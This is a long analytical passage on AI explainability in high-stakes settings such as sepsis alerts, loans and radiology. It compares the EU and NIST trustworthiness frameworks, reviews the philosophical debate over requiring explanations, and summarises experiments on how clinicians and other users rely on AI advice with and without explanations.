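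NIST says it is revising the framework. America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these topics directly concerns explanations or security, so the instruction is more obviously relevant to the part about fairness.

The table below applies the two lists to the maker of a sepsis alert. The headings come from the documents, and the details are illustrative.

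| Concern | Under the EU guidelines, the maker would | Under the NIST framework, the maker would |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | *Technical robustness and safety:* test accuracy and provide a fallback for when the software fails. | *Valid and reliable:* test on patients like those the hospital treats, count false alarms and missed cases, and keep monitoring. |
| Understanding | *Transparency:* state what the alert can and cannot do, keep traceable records, and explain individual alerts where possible. | *Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable:* fit information to the reader's role, and describe how the model works and why it flagged this patient. |
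| Attack and misuse | *Technical robustness and safety:* make the alert resistant to forged readings and other attacks. | *Secure and resilient:* guard against forged readings, poisoned training data and theft, and plan for recovery. |
| Human control | *Human agency and oversight:* let staff question and override an alert. | *Safe:* let staff intervene or shut the software down if it misbehaves. |
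| Patient data | *Privacy and data governance:* control access to records and check their quality. | *Privacy-enhanced:* use as little identifying data as possible. |
| Unequal treatment | *Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:* check whether the alert misses more cases in some groups. | *Fair, with harmful bias managed:* look for bias in the data, the hospital's practices and the way staff read alerts. |
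| Responsibility | *Accountability:* allow audits and give patients a route to redress. | *Accountable and transparent:* record who made which decisions about design and use. |
| Wider effects | *Environmental and societal well-being:* consider effects such as energy use and the loss of nurses' skills. | No separate characteristic. |

The lists agree closely on making systems understandable and resistant to attack. They differ more on human control, which the EU group makes a separate requirement and NIST treats as only one of several ways to achieve safety. In Henderson, the protocol did not let nurses question the alert, a fault that the EU wording would directly cover. But the hospital, rather than the maker, is usually responsible for a protocol, so a list would not have helped if only the maker had followed it.

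### Different explanations for different people

Both lists include explanations suited to the people who receive them. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission developed this idea in more detail in TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability published in September 2025. It defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour (ISO/IEC, 2025), so a system can be explainable to its engineers but not to its users.

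The specification covers the aims of users, developers, auditors, regulators and the people a system makes decisions about, among others. Developers want to find and fix faults, so they need explanations that refer to the system's inner workings. A loan applicant would find those incomprehensible and is better served by an explanation that identifies factors they can understand and change. A doctor may want one kind of explanation when deciding whether to overrule an unusual diagnosis, and another when telling a patient about a serious illness.

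For the sepsis alert, an engineer would want to know that the model responds to doctors' orders for blood tests. A nurse would want to know which reading to retake, and a regulator would want to know whether the same fault affects every hospital that uses the software.

ISO/IEC allow an explanation for end users to favour comprehension over faithfulness. Their definitions also distinguish a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, from a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision whether or not they affected it. Either counts as an explanation if it is expressed in an understandable form. Suppose a model raised a sepsis alert because a doctor had ordered a blood test, but the explanation shown to the nurse cited the patient's fever and low blood pressure. Those signs could justify suspecting sepsis, but the explanation would mislead the nurse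 about how much evidence the alert added, since the alert only reflected the doctor's suspicion.

A simplified explanation may do little harm if it leaves out causes the user can't act on. Simplifying is riskier when someone has to decide whether to believe the output, because a plausible justification can make a bad output look sound. Anyone buying a system because it is "explainable" under this specification should therefore ask whether its explanations are rationales or justifications.

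ISO/IEC say in the specification that explanations can help developers make a system safer and more robust by exposing bugs, but warn that inappropriate disclosure can violate security, privacy or confidentiality. A faithful account of a sepsis model's weaknesses might therefore be appropriate for its engineers but not for its public website. ISO/IEC define trustworthiness as the ability to meet people's expectations "in a verifiable way", which is close to Jacovi and colleagues' idea of keeping a contract.

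### Being able to intervene

Understanding an alert is of limited use to someone with no power to act on that understanding. Melissa Beebe suspected that the alert in California was mistaken but drew the blood anyway. Xu (2026) reviews the field's frameworks in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* and condenses their principles into nine. One is "human controllability", meaning that people can understand, influence, oversee and override a system. Xu lists it separately from transparency and explainability, and from safety and reliability.

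*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) treats the ability to intervene as a requirement of its own. Herrmann argues that the power to review a system is inseparable from the power to intervene in it, because people who see something going wrong have to be able to react. Herrmann defines an intervention as a temporary change, after which the system resumes normal work, whereas an emergency stop ends the process and reconfiguration changes the system permanently. Interventions should be rare, since a system that needs constant correction ought to be reconfigured or replaced.

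Herrmann orders interventions in decisions about individual cases by the mental effort they take. The simplest is to reject an output. A user could also modify the decision for the case at hand, or change the data, thresholds or rules behind it. It takes more effort to try out changes and see their effects, or to set different rules for certain future cases. In Henderson, the protocol gave staff no way to dismiss the alert, to accept it but order dopamine instead of fluids, or to raise the threshold for a patient with kidney failure.

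Herrmann also holds that explanations are indispensable to intervention. He considers the objection that a driver who sees a self-parking car heading for the soil around a tree can take the wheel without knowing anything about the parking software. Herrmann replies that the driver should still know whether the car has no sensor for this hazard, has a dirty camera, or has misread its data.

The reply shows that explanations help people choose a good intervention, but not that every intervention needs an explanation. Adam Hart had good reason to refuse the fluids once he saw the dialysis catheter, whatever had set off the alert. An explanation would have mattered more for the next patient, by helping staff work out whether the problem was likely to recur.

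Some of Herrmann's proposals are poorly suited to hospitals. In one example, a plant operator who has a spare pump ignores a warning that the current one is about to fail, to find out whether the warning was right. Nurses can't test a sepsis alert by leaving the patient untreated. But they or their managers could follow another of Herrmann's suggestions and check how a different threshold would have performed on past cases.

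Letting staff intervene also creates a security risk. If a nurse can raise the threshold for a patient, so can an intruder who has stolen her password. A hospital that gives its staff more control would need to verify who is making each change and keep a record of it.

Herrmann's earlier paper, *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2024), connects understanding with misuse. Herrmann narrowed 795 search results to 13 papers, added five from their reference lists, and sorted 44 points from the 18 papers into eight groups, including transparency, autonomy and safety. Herrmann then used these groups to revise older principles for jointly designing technology and work. Under the revised principles, colleagues as well as software should help to explain what an AI system does. People should also be able to find out whose interests shaped the system's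 design, training and selection, which could help them detect whether anyone has an interest in misusing it. For example, a nurse who learned that an insurer had helped to choose a sepsis model would have reason to ask who else received the scores.

Research on human-centred AI has given less attention to security than to explainability. Xu describes a review by Capel and Brereton of more than 250 studies, which found four main themes, none of them security: explainable AI, human-centred design and evaluation, teamwork between people and AI, and ethical AI. Xu's own triangular framework puts security and robustness under technology, interpretability and controllability under human factors, and ethics at the third corner. Under the framework, a system must satisfy all three to be workable. The division is a sensible way to organise expertise, but some problems involve both technology and human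 factors, such as a forged reading that a nurse could catch with the right display.

### Ranking the items and testing for them

Critics object that such lists do not rank their items or provide a way to test for them. Xu, who supports human-centred AI, agrees that the principles often conflict, overlap and are hard to translate into technical requirements. Explainability may conflict with performance, for example. Herrmann finds another conflict between requiring a system to give accurate, correct results and requiring it to offer several different ones for people to choose from. Shneiderman counts more than 400 reports on responsible AI and says that engineers need specific guidelines and assessment criteria "to know when they have done a good job", but his paper on the grid leaves detailed guidelines for fairness and explainability to others.

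The frameworks partly address how to rank their requirements and handle conflicts between them. NIST treats being valid and reliable as a necessary condition for trustworthiness and the base for the other characteristics. It also connects accountability and transparency to all the others. It relies on human judgment for metrics and thresholds because some characteristics matter more in some settings than in others. The EU group gave its seven requirements equal importance, but told makers to identify conflicts, reason about them and document their decisions. If makers could find no ethically acceptable compromise, they should not go ahead with the system in that form. According to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the group said more about such conflicts in the final version than in its draft, and the Commission planned a pilot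 phase from June 2019. The guidelines include a list of questions makers can use to assess their own systems.

The ISO/IEC specification comes closer to a test for explanations. It covers how to evaluate the part of a system that produces them, and defines "behavioural accuracy" as how closely the outcomes people expect from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. The explanations for a set of alerts would score well if a nurse who had read them could predict which new patients would trigger the software. But an explanation could pass that test and still be unfaithful, because two different causes can produce the same pattern of alerts. For example, an explanation might cite fever and low blood pressure when the software is actually responding to the blood tests that doctors order for the same patients.

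General frameworks can reasonably omit thresholds. A false alarm rate that nurses can tolerate might be unacceptable in a car's emergency brakes, and a film recommendation needs much less explanation than a refused loan. But without thresholds, makers can choose levels that suit them and still claim to have followed the framework. Self-assessment offers little protection against this, so Shneiderman's demand for independent oversight matters more than how many requirements a framework lists.

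The frameworks also leave open whether explanations should be required. A hospital following NIST's advice could use an opaque sepsis alert because of its strong test results, clear label and good security, and document why the hospital accepted the loss of interpretability. Another hospital could follow the same advice and refuse the alert because nobody could explain its outputs faithfully.

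## The philosophical dispute over requiring explanations in high-stakes uses

The academic literature would not settle which of these two hospitals was right. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, searched six databases for arguments about whether medical AI has to be explainable. They found 34 publications, spread over six years and 25 journals, and marked each as for or against. They found no consensus and no trend over time, so neither side can claim that the experts agree with it. The count covers only medicine, and it cannot show whose arguments are better.

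### Medicine's unexplained treatments

Opponents of a requirement often start from a 2019 essay by the philosopher Alex John London. London's main premise is that doctors have always used treatments nobody could explain. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades to stabilise patients' moods, though how it works is still uncertain. Treatments based on plausible theories, meanwhile, have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

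London concludes that when doctors don't know the underlying causes, careful testing is a better guide than an explanation of how something works. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it, some patients' diseases will go undiagnosed and other patients will have unnecessary tests.

London also rejects the usual lesson drawn from the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. In the passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, London argues that the model correctly predicted the risk of death under the usual care, and that the mistake would be using it for a different purpose. This is a fair reply, but somebody still has to notice that the prediction depends on the treatment, which is easier with a model people can read.

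Chan, who wrote on opaque medical AI in 2023, thinks the comparison with lithium fails. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works but knows which facts about the patient led to the prescription. If the patient's age or ethnicity was rare in the clinical trials, the doctor can decide against lithium. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can also compare a patient with the people in an opaque model's training data. But this helps only with differences the doctor thinks to check, and few would think to check whether their own orders for blood tests had affected a sepsis score.

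Test results also carry over to new places and times less reliably for models than for drugs. One publication in the review describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) adds that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. These differences are reasons to test a model repeatedly and in each hospital, but not by themselves reasons to require an explanation of every output, since an explanation can look sensible in a hospital where the model performs badly.

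### Belief in a reliable process

London's argument needs an account of why good test results justify a doctor in believing a particular output. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base one on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On their view, if an opaque program usually calculates chemotherapy doses correctly, staff are justified in believing that a particular dose is right, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

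"Reliable" means more here than a high score on one test. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence:

- checks of the program against known solutions and experimental data;
- analysis of whether its results depend on quirks of the model;
- its record of successes and failures in use;
- the judgment of experts in the field.

Expert knowledge can rule out a system that scores well. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality, so they can reject the program whatever its test results.

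Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations only move the problem. If a second program displays the reasons for a sepsis alert, a nurse needs some reason to believe the display describes the first program correctly. A third program to check the display would raise the same problem. This is a good objection to relying on an untested post hoc explanation. It has much less force against an interpretable model, because the nurse or an engineer can read the computation itself.

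Their position on transparency is not entirely consistent. They say that reliability can justify belief without transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. Véliz and colleagues point out this inconsistency.

Even a justified belief does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. For the baby's safety, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the infection may never develop. Both groups can accept the prediction, so doctors cannot choose between these options based on its reliability alone. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to deliberate about outputs and patients to choose among treatments. Vallor and Wu (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, likewise hold that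 using a model may need more moral justification than its reliability provides.

Véliz and colleagues doubt that factual and moral questions can be separated so neatly. If an opaque program recommends a course of chemotherapy, neither doctor nor patient can tell whether the recommendation favors a longer life over less pain. Durán and Jongsma respond that the program should rank several suitable treatments and the doctor should discuss them with the patient. This gives the patient a choice, but a ranking can reflect the same hidden preference.

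A model can also become less reliable without anyone noticing. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that has learned, correctly, that patients living near a toxic factory are more likely to have severe cancer. The factory closes and the risk falls, but the model keeps recommending surgery that some of these patients don't need. They think only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment, because it is hard to recognise afterwards. An explanation that listed the patient's postcode might reveal it sooner, at least to a doctor who knew the factory had closed.

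### What explanations can deliver

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) asks what purposes explanations serve and whether those purposes could be met another way. Buijsman summarises three purposes she considers. The first is to justify believing an output, and Krishnan, like Durán and Jongsma, thinks reliability is enough for that. The second is to detect discrimination, which auditors can do by comparing outcomes across groups, without looking inside the model. The third is to help people reconcile their own judgment with a conflicting output. Krishnan suggests that for this they need to know only which features the model considered.

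The point about discrimination is persuasive but limited. Comparing outcomes can show that a lender refuses women more often than men with similar finances, and developers have ways to reduce the gap in an opaque model. But the comparison does not show whether a particular woman's sex affected her application.

Krishnan also distinguishes the causes of an output from its justification. In a comparison reported in Pedeferri's (2021) summary of *Against Interpretability*, someone who asks a person for the reasons behind an answer does not want to hear which neurons fired. A complete causal account of a neural network could be just as unhelpful. But Krishnan does not say that people should abandon the idea of interpretability, and her argument leaves room for explanations wherever nothing else serves the purpose.

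Post hoc explanations may fail to provide even the causes. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to achieve what their supporters hope for in decisions about individual patients. Their argument is against a particular safeguard, so a person could accept it and still think that patients deserve explanations, or that hospitals should use models that don't need post hoc ones.

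*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) explains the difficulty with LIME, a widely used explanation method. Suppose a bank's opaque model refuses Steve a loan. LIME builds a simple formula that gives the same answer in Steve's case, and presents the formula's weights for factors such as income and debt as the reasons for the refusal. But the bank's model may separate good applicants from bad ones along a curve, while LIME's formula is a straight line, which can match a curve closely only around one point. Another applicant, Stacey, would get a formula with different weights. Steve's weights therefore describe a formula that agrees with the bank's model about him but may not resemble how the model reached its answer.

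SHAP, the other leading method, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, as two friends might split a taxi fare according to how much each adds to the cost. Babic and colleagues think it has the same weakness, because a fair division of credit doesn't necessarily describe how the model works.

They propose asking instead whether the use of a system is justifiable, meaning roughly that there is an acceptable ethical case for how its expected benefits and harms are distributed among people. For a program that allocates donated organs, the important question is whether the pattern of allocation is fair, which an account of the computation would not answer. They compare this to an appeal court, which examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not try to discover the judge's true motives.

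Babic and colleagues argue that understanding is not sufficient for trust. They imagine a fully transparent organ program that is fair except that it penalises patients who drive red sports cars. Anyone who understood the program would trust it less. But the example also shows that understanding is useful, because it reveals a defect that a comparison of outcomes would miss unless somebody thought to sort patients by their cars.

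### What institutions owe the people they decide about

Supporters of a requirement often hold that people are entitled to explanations even when explanations don't improve results. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, whom Blackman and Veerapen treat as London's main opponents, proposed adding explicability to the four established principles of medical ethics: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. They define explicability as being able to understand how a system works and knowing who is responsible for it.

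A principle of explicability is weaker than a requirement. Doctors regularly weigh principles against each other, and the principle of doing good could favour an opaque model that saves more lives. Anyone who uses the principle of explicability to justify a ban on opaque models has to argue that it should take priority when the two conflict.

Vredenburgh's 2022 case for a right to explanation rests on what she calls informed self-advocacy. As Buijsman presents it, people need to be able to put forward their own interests, plan their lives around the rules that apply to them, and have mistakes and unfairness corrected afterwards. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan needs to know why in order to do any of these. She may want to supply missing information, save more before applying again, or complain that the bank confused her with somebody else. Without an explanation, she would lose the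 ability to influence what happens to her, even if the bank's decisions were the same either way.

Lazar (2024) argues that institutions gain power over people by using AI, and that in a democracy those who exercise power must use legitimate procedures and have proper authority. Explanations help people check that they do. An institution that secretly made the best possible decision in every case would still fail these requirements, because the people under its power could not hold it to account.

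These arguments fit credit and public benefits well, because the institution has power over applicants, who can act on the reasons it gives. They fit an emergency sepsis alert less well, because a patient with dangerously low blood pressure mainly needs the right treatment quickly and is not trying to plan around the hospital's rules. The patient may have an interest in an explanation later, if the treatment went wrong.

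Chan extends the case to medicine, arguing that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis to respect patients' dignity and autonomy, and that an explanation can help a patient accept bad news. Blackman and Veerapen reply that informed consent has always concerned the risks and benefits of a treatment, not its mechanism. They cite estimates that up to two in three patients have some symptom for which doctors can give no biomedical cause. This comparison supports a doctor who admits that nobody knows the cause of an illness more than it supports one who recommends surgery and can say only that a usually reliable program advised it.

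An institution can provide some of what Vredenburgh and Lazar want without explaining how its model works internally. It can publish what the system is supposed to achieve, how well it performs, what biases it has and how people can challenge it. Buijsman, who has proposed such a scheme, says it lets people object to the system as a whole but not to the reasoning in their own case. This is a limitation because a system that is acceptable overall can still treat an individual applicant wrongly.

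### Interpretable models and the supposed loss of accuracy

London and many of his critics assume that hospitals have to choose between an accurate opaque model and a less accurate one that people can understand. Rudin (2019) rejects this assumption in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, and wants developers to use interpretable models where the stakes are high instead of explaining opaque ones. A post hoc explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. It must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user usually can't tell which.

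Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. When data come as a table of meaningful measurements, such as age, income or blood pressure, simple models often do about as well as complex ones once developers have prepared the data carefully. In her best-known example, three rules were about as accurate on data from a Florida county as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules may still be unfair, but a defendant can read and dispute them.

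Other evidence also counts against a general trade-off. Buijsman cites four studies, including work on public policy and fraud detection, that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate. The Next Web (2020), in an article about Rudin's paper, says whether there is a trade-off depends on the problem and the data available.

Useful interpretable models are harder to build for text and images. Individual pixels mean little to a reader, so a short list of rules about them would not help much. Babic and colleagues think interpretable models are worth using where developers can build them, but that an equally accurate one may be hard to find for such data, and sometimes may not exist. They and Buijsman cite one of the same studies, and their readings of it are compatible, because some tasks may lack a good interpretable model even if there is no general trade-off between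 accuracy and interpretability.

Blackman and Veerapen make a mathematical argument that a requirement can never improve the best achievable performance. Let *M* be the set of all models that could do a task, *I* the explainable ones among them, and *A*(*m*) the accuracy of a model *m*. Since every member of *I* is also in *M*:

max *A*(*m*) over *I* ≤ max *A*(*m*) over *M*

The inequality is true, but it allows the two sides to be equal, so requiring a simpler form may not reduce accuracy. It also concerns the best possible model, whereas a hospital has to choose among models that developers have found using limited data. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data and then do worse on new patients. A simpler form is one protection against this, though Blackman and Veerapen point out that developers have others, such as holding back some of the data for testing. The inequality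 therefore does not show which of two actual sepsis models is better.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote compares post hoc explanation, reliabilism and models designed to be interpretable, and finds interpretable design the most promising. Grote considers opacity a problem in medicine when it prevents people from ensuring that a model will work in new settings, or makes it harder for doctors to make good decisions with it. Sepsis models mostly use vital signs and laboratory results, the kind of data suited to Rudin's proposal, so a hospital has good reason to ask for an interpretable model before accepting an opaque one.

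### From an accurate model to an accurate decision

If an interpretable model is slightly less accurate than an opaque one, London's reasoning would favour the opaque model. Buijsman argues that this does not follow, even if only outcomes matter. In most high-stakes uses a person acts on the model's output, so patients' outcomes depend on both the model's accuracy and how that person responds to the output.

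A more accurate model can make that response worse. Buijsman describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters using an 85% accurate system did worse overall than those using a 75% accurate one. They also spent less time on the task, apparently because they left more of the thinking to the software. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reverse London's phrase on similar grounds, suggesting that a preference for accurate opaque systems could be a lethal prejudice.

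A short calculation shows how large the effect might be. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that staff catch, and *o* the share of its correct outputs that staff wrongly override. If the output is a simple yes or no, so that rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, then:

final accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *a*·*o*

The table applies this to 1,000 patients, using invented figures. The opaque model is 90% accurate, and staff catch 10% of its errors. The interpretable model is 86% accurate, but staff can follow its reasoning and catch 40% of its errors. In both cases, staff wrongly override 2% of correct outputs.

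| | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 900 | 860 |
| Errors that staff catch | + 10 | + 56 |
| Correct outputs that staff override | − 18 | − 17 |
| Final decision is right | 892 (89.2%) | 899 (89.9%) |

The less accurate model gives slightly better decisions. To find the break-even point, set the interpretable model's final accuracy equal to 89.2%:

0.86 + 0.14*c* − 0.86 × 0.02 = 0.892, so *c* ≈ 0.35

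Staff therefore have to catch about 35% of the interpretable model's errors before that model is worth choosing on these grounds. The result also depends on the other figures. If being able to follow the model also made staff overconfident in their objections, and they overrode 3% of its correct outputs instead of 2%, its final accuracy would fall to 89.0%, below the opaque model's. If the opaque model were 95% accurate, staff would have to catch about two-thirds of the interpretable model's errors to match it.

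A hospital has to measure *c* by giving staff cases with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong, and counting how many errors they catch. Nobody can work it out by inspecting the model or calling it interpretable. The hospital should measure *o* the same way. It would also want to count missed cases of sepsis separately from false alarms, because the formula treats the two as equally bad.

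The calculation does not show that explanations generally raise *c*. Buijsman accepts that common post hoc explanations have improved decisions little or not at all in most experiments, but attributes this to their failure to make people understand the models. That may be right, since participants were usually no better at predicting what the model would do. But this explanation leaves much of the case for explanations people do understand resting on a few studies and the observation that people give each other reasons when a decision matters.

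### Correcting mistakes afterwards

Outcomes also depend on what happens after a decision. A loan applicant might agree with every fact in her file and still think the bank drew the wrong conclusion. Buijsman argues that she can't dispute the reasoning without knowing what it was, and that the bank's accuracy figures won't help her do so. One proposal would let her suggest a different rule for deciding such cases and have the bank compare it with the current one. But with an opaque model, nobody knows exactly how the current rule separates approvals from refusals, so it is hard to say what her alternative would change.

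Institutions also need to find the causes of mistakes to avoid repeating them. When a Tesla mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed down on a motorway, people could see the resemblance without studying the software, but subtler errors are harder to diagnose. Buijsman admits that hoping for precise repairs may be "wishful thinking", because even when developers know what went wrong, they often have little choice but to retrain the model on different data.

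This part of the argument supports keeping good records and giving people a way to complain at least as much as it supports explaining every output. For example, a hospital could discover from its records that an alert often fails for patients with kidney disease and stop using it for them before anyone knows why it fails.

### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Nobody can yet properly explain many opaque models, so a strict requirement would keep them out of all high-stakes uses. Buijsman thinks that would go too far. Following a suggestion Robbins made in 2019, Buijsman would allow an opaque model in any role that still lets people explain the final decision.

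Buijsman gives three examples of such roles:

- **Suggesting tests for sepsis.** An experimental system proposes possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty, without saying whether the patient has sepsis. Doctors can then explain their diagnosis from the test results.
- **Screening for breast cancer.** In a Swedish trial, one radiologist and one AI system examined each mammogram independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either found signs of cancer, the woman went for further tests. The arrangement saved work and detected more cancers.
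- **Paying insurance claims.** A health insurer's software automatically pays claims that score highly. An employee examines all the others without AI help, and can give reasons for any refusal.

In each case the model's output differs from the decision that most needs explaining, or a person reaches that decision independently. Buijsman would avoid systems whose output is nearly the final decision and where a person only checks it. The protocol in Henderson is a clear example of such a system, since it went straight from a sepsis alert to an order for fluids.

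The examples are not equally convincing. If only the AI system flags a woman, she has to undergo further tests, and the radiologist who saw nothing wrong can't tell her why. Buijsman acknowledges that false alarms can be very costly. In the insurance case, employees know that the software did not approve any of the claims they receive, which could make them suspicious of the claims before reading them. A doctor who always orders the tests that a program suggests may gradually lose the ability to notice when the program has left one out.

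Blackman and Veerapen agree that opaque systems should not make clinical decisions on their own, but they accept a doctor using an opaque output as one piece of information among many. They say their opponents often confuse using an opaque model with letting it decide. Their disagreement with Buijsman is therefore mostly about how well people check outputs in practice. Blackman and Veerapen cite research in which clinicians struggled to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones as evidence that explanations may not help. But if clinicians struggle to do this, they are also a less dependable safeguard against an opaque model's mistakes.

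COMPOSER falls between the two kinds of role. Its alert is close to a diagnosis, which counts against it on Buijsman's view, but nurses could decline to act on the alert or pass the case to a doctor, who could examine the patient and give independent reasons for treatment. Buijsman also concedes that there is no objection based on outcomes to an opaque system that leads to better results despite being difficult to check and correct. Better evidence that COMPOSER reduced deaths would therefore answer most of his argument against using it, though a patient could still ask the doctor to explain the treatment.

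## Experiments on people who decide with AI explanations

Buijsman's reply to London depends on how many of a model's errors people catch and how many of its correct outputs they wrongly override. Both have to be measured, and researchers in computer science, psychology and medicine have tried to do so. They give people a series of decisions with known answers, provide AI advice with or without an explanation, and compare the results.

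### How researchers measure reliance

Agreeing with correct advice doesn't always mean relying on it. If a doctor has already decided that a patient has pneumonia, an AI prediction of pneumonia doesn't change the diagnosis. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore borrows a design from research on human advisers. Participants decide alone, see the AI's advice with or without an explanation, and then decide again. The paper looks only at cases where the first decision and the advice differed, because only those cases show whether someone relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

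They calculate two rates:

correct switching = right answers adopted from the AI ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

standing firm = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose a doctor judges whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour. Alone, she gets 70 right, and the AI gets 80 right. Both get 60 right and 10 wrong, which leaves 20 that only the AI gets right and 10 that only the doctor does. The table shows what might happen after she sees the AI's advice, assuming that she never changes her mind when the AI agrees with her. All the figures are invented.

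| | Advice alone | With an explanation that helps her judge the advice | With an explanation that makes her follow it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first (60 scans) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Switches correctly (20 scans) | 8 (40%) | 12 (60%) | 14 (70%) |
| Stands firm (10 scans) | 8 (80%) | 9 (90%) | 5 (50%) |
| Final decision is right | 76 | 81 | 79 |

Both explanations improve her accuracy, but the first makes her better at telling right advice from wrong, while the second just makes her follow the advice more often. The second helps only because the AI is right in two-thirds of their disagreements. If the AI had been right in 15 disagreements and she had been right in another 15, she would have got 18 of the 30 right with or without the second explanation, but with it she would have abandoned more of her own correct diagnoses. An experiment that reports only accuracy can't distinguish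 these two effects.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but they chose 16 reviews on which it was wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw the words that had most influenced the AI, highlighted using LIME. Correct switching rose from 29.6% without highlighting to 38.9% with it. The rate of standing firm was 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

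Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlighting did more than make people follow the AI. That may be right, but the rise in switching was only just significant. The participants were also poor at the task. They got about 55% of reviews right on their own, and the AI's advice did not make either group significantly more accurate.

Other explanations have improved one rate but worsened the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found more correct switching when explanations included examples than when they showed only the importance of each feature. But people who saw examples stood firm less often than people who saw no explanation. The estimates were very imprecise, with the drop in standing firm somewhere between 1% and 25%.

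### Trials with clinicians

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

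The clinicians saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. They randomly assigned about half the clinicians to also see heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most affected the prediction. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

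| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the points of accuracy lost to the biased model, which was not a statistically significant difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit. But even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

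The heatmaps showed signs of the model's bias. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model's heatmap highlighted the patient's bones instead of the lungs, because bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have. Jabbour comments that clinicians have to understand both an explanation and what it conveys. Here, they had to notice the highlighted bones, remember that bones reveal age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut.

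In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to judge from 25 brain scans whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of its type. The neurosurgeons decided alone, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and a third time after seeing a heatmap meant to explain it. Their average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap as well. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The AI alone was 88.0% accurate.

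The counts in this study give the two rates that Schemmer and colleagues use. In 94 decisions the neurosurgeons were initially wrong and the AI was right, and they switched in 36 of them (38%) after seeing the prediction. In another 50 they were initially right and the AI was wrong, and they kept their answer in 42 (84%). The prediction alone therefore corrected 36 mistakes and caused 8, but the neurosurgeons did not follow it in most of the cases where it would have corrected them.

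The heatmaps changed only 13 of 759 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. In three of the nine, a neurosurgeon corrected a mistake that the AI had also made, which is what supporters of explanations hope for. In two of the four, a neurosurgeon abandoned a correct answer that the AI had also given.

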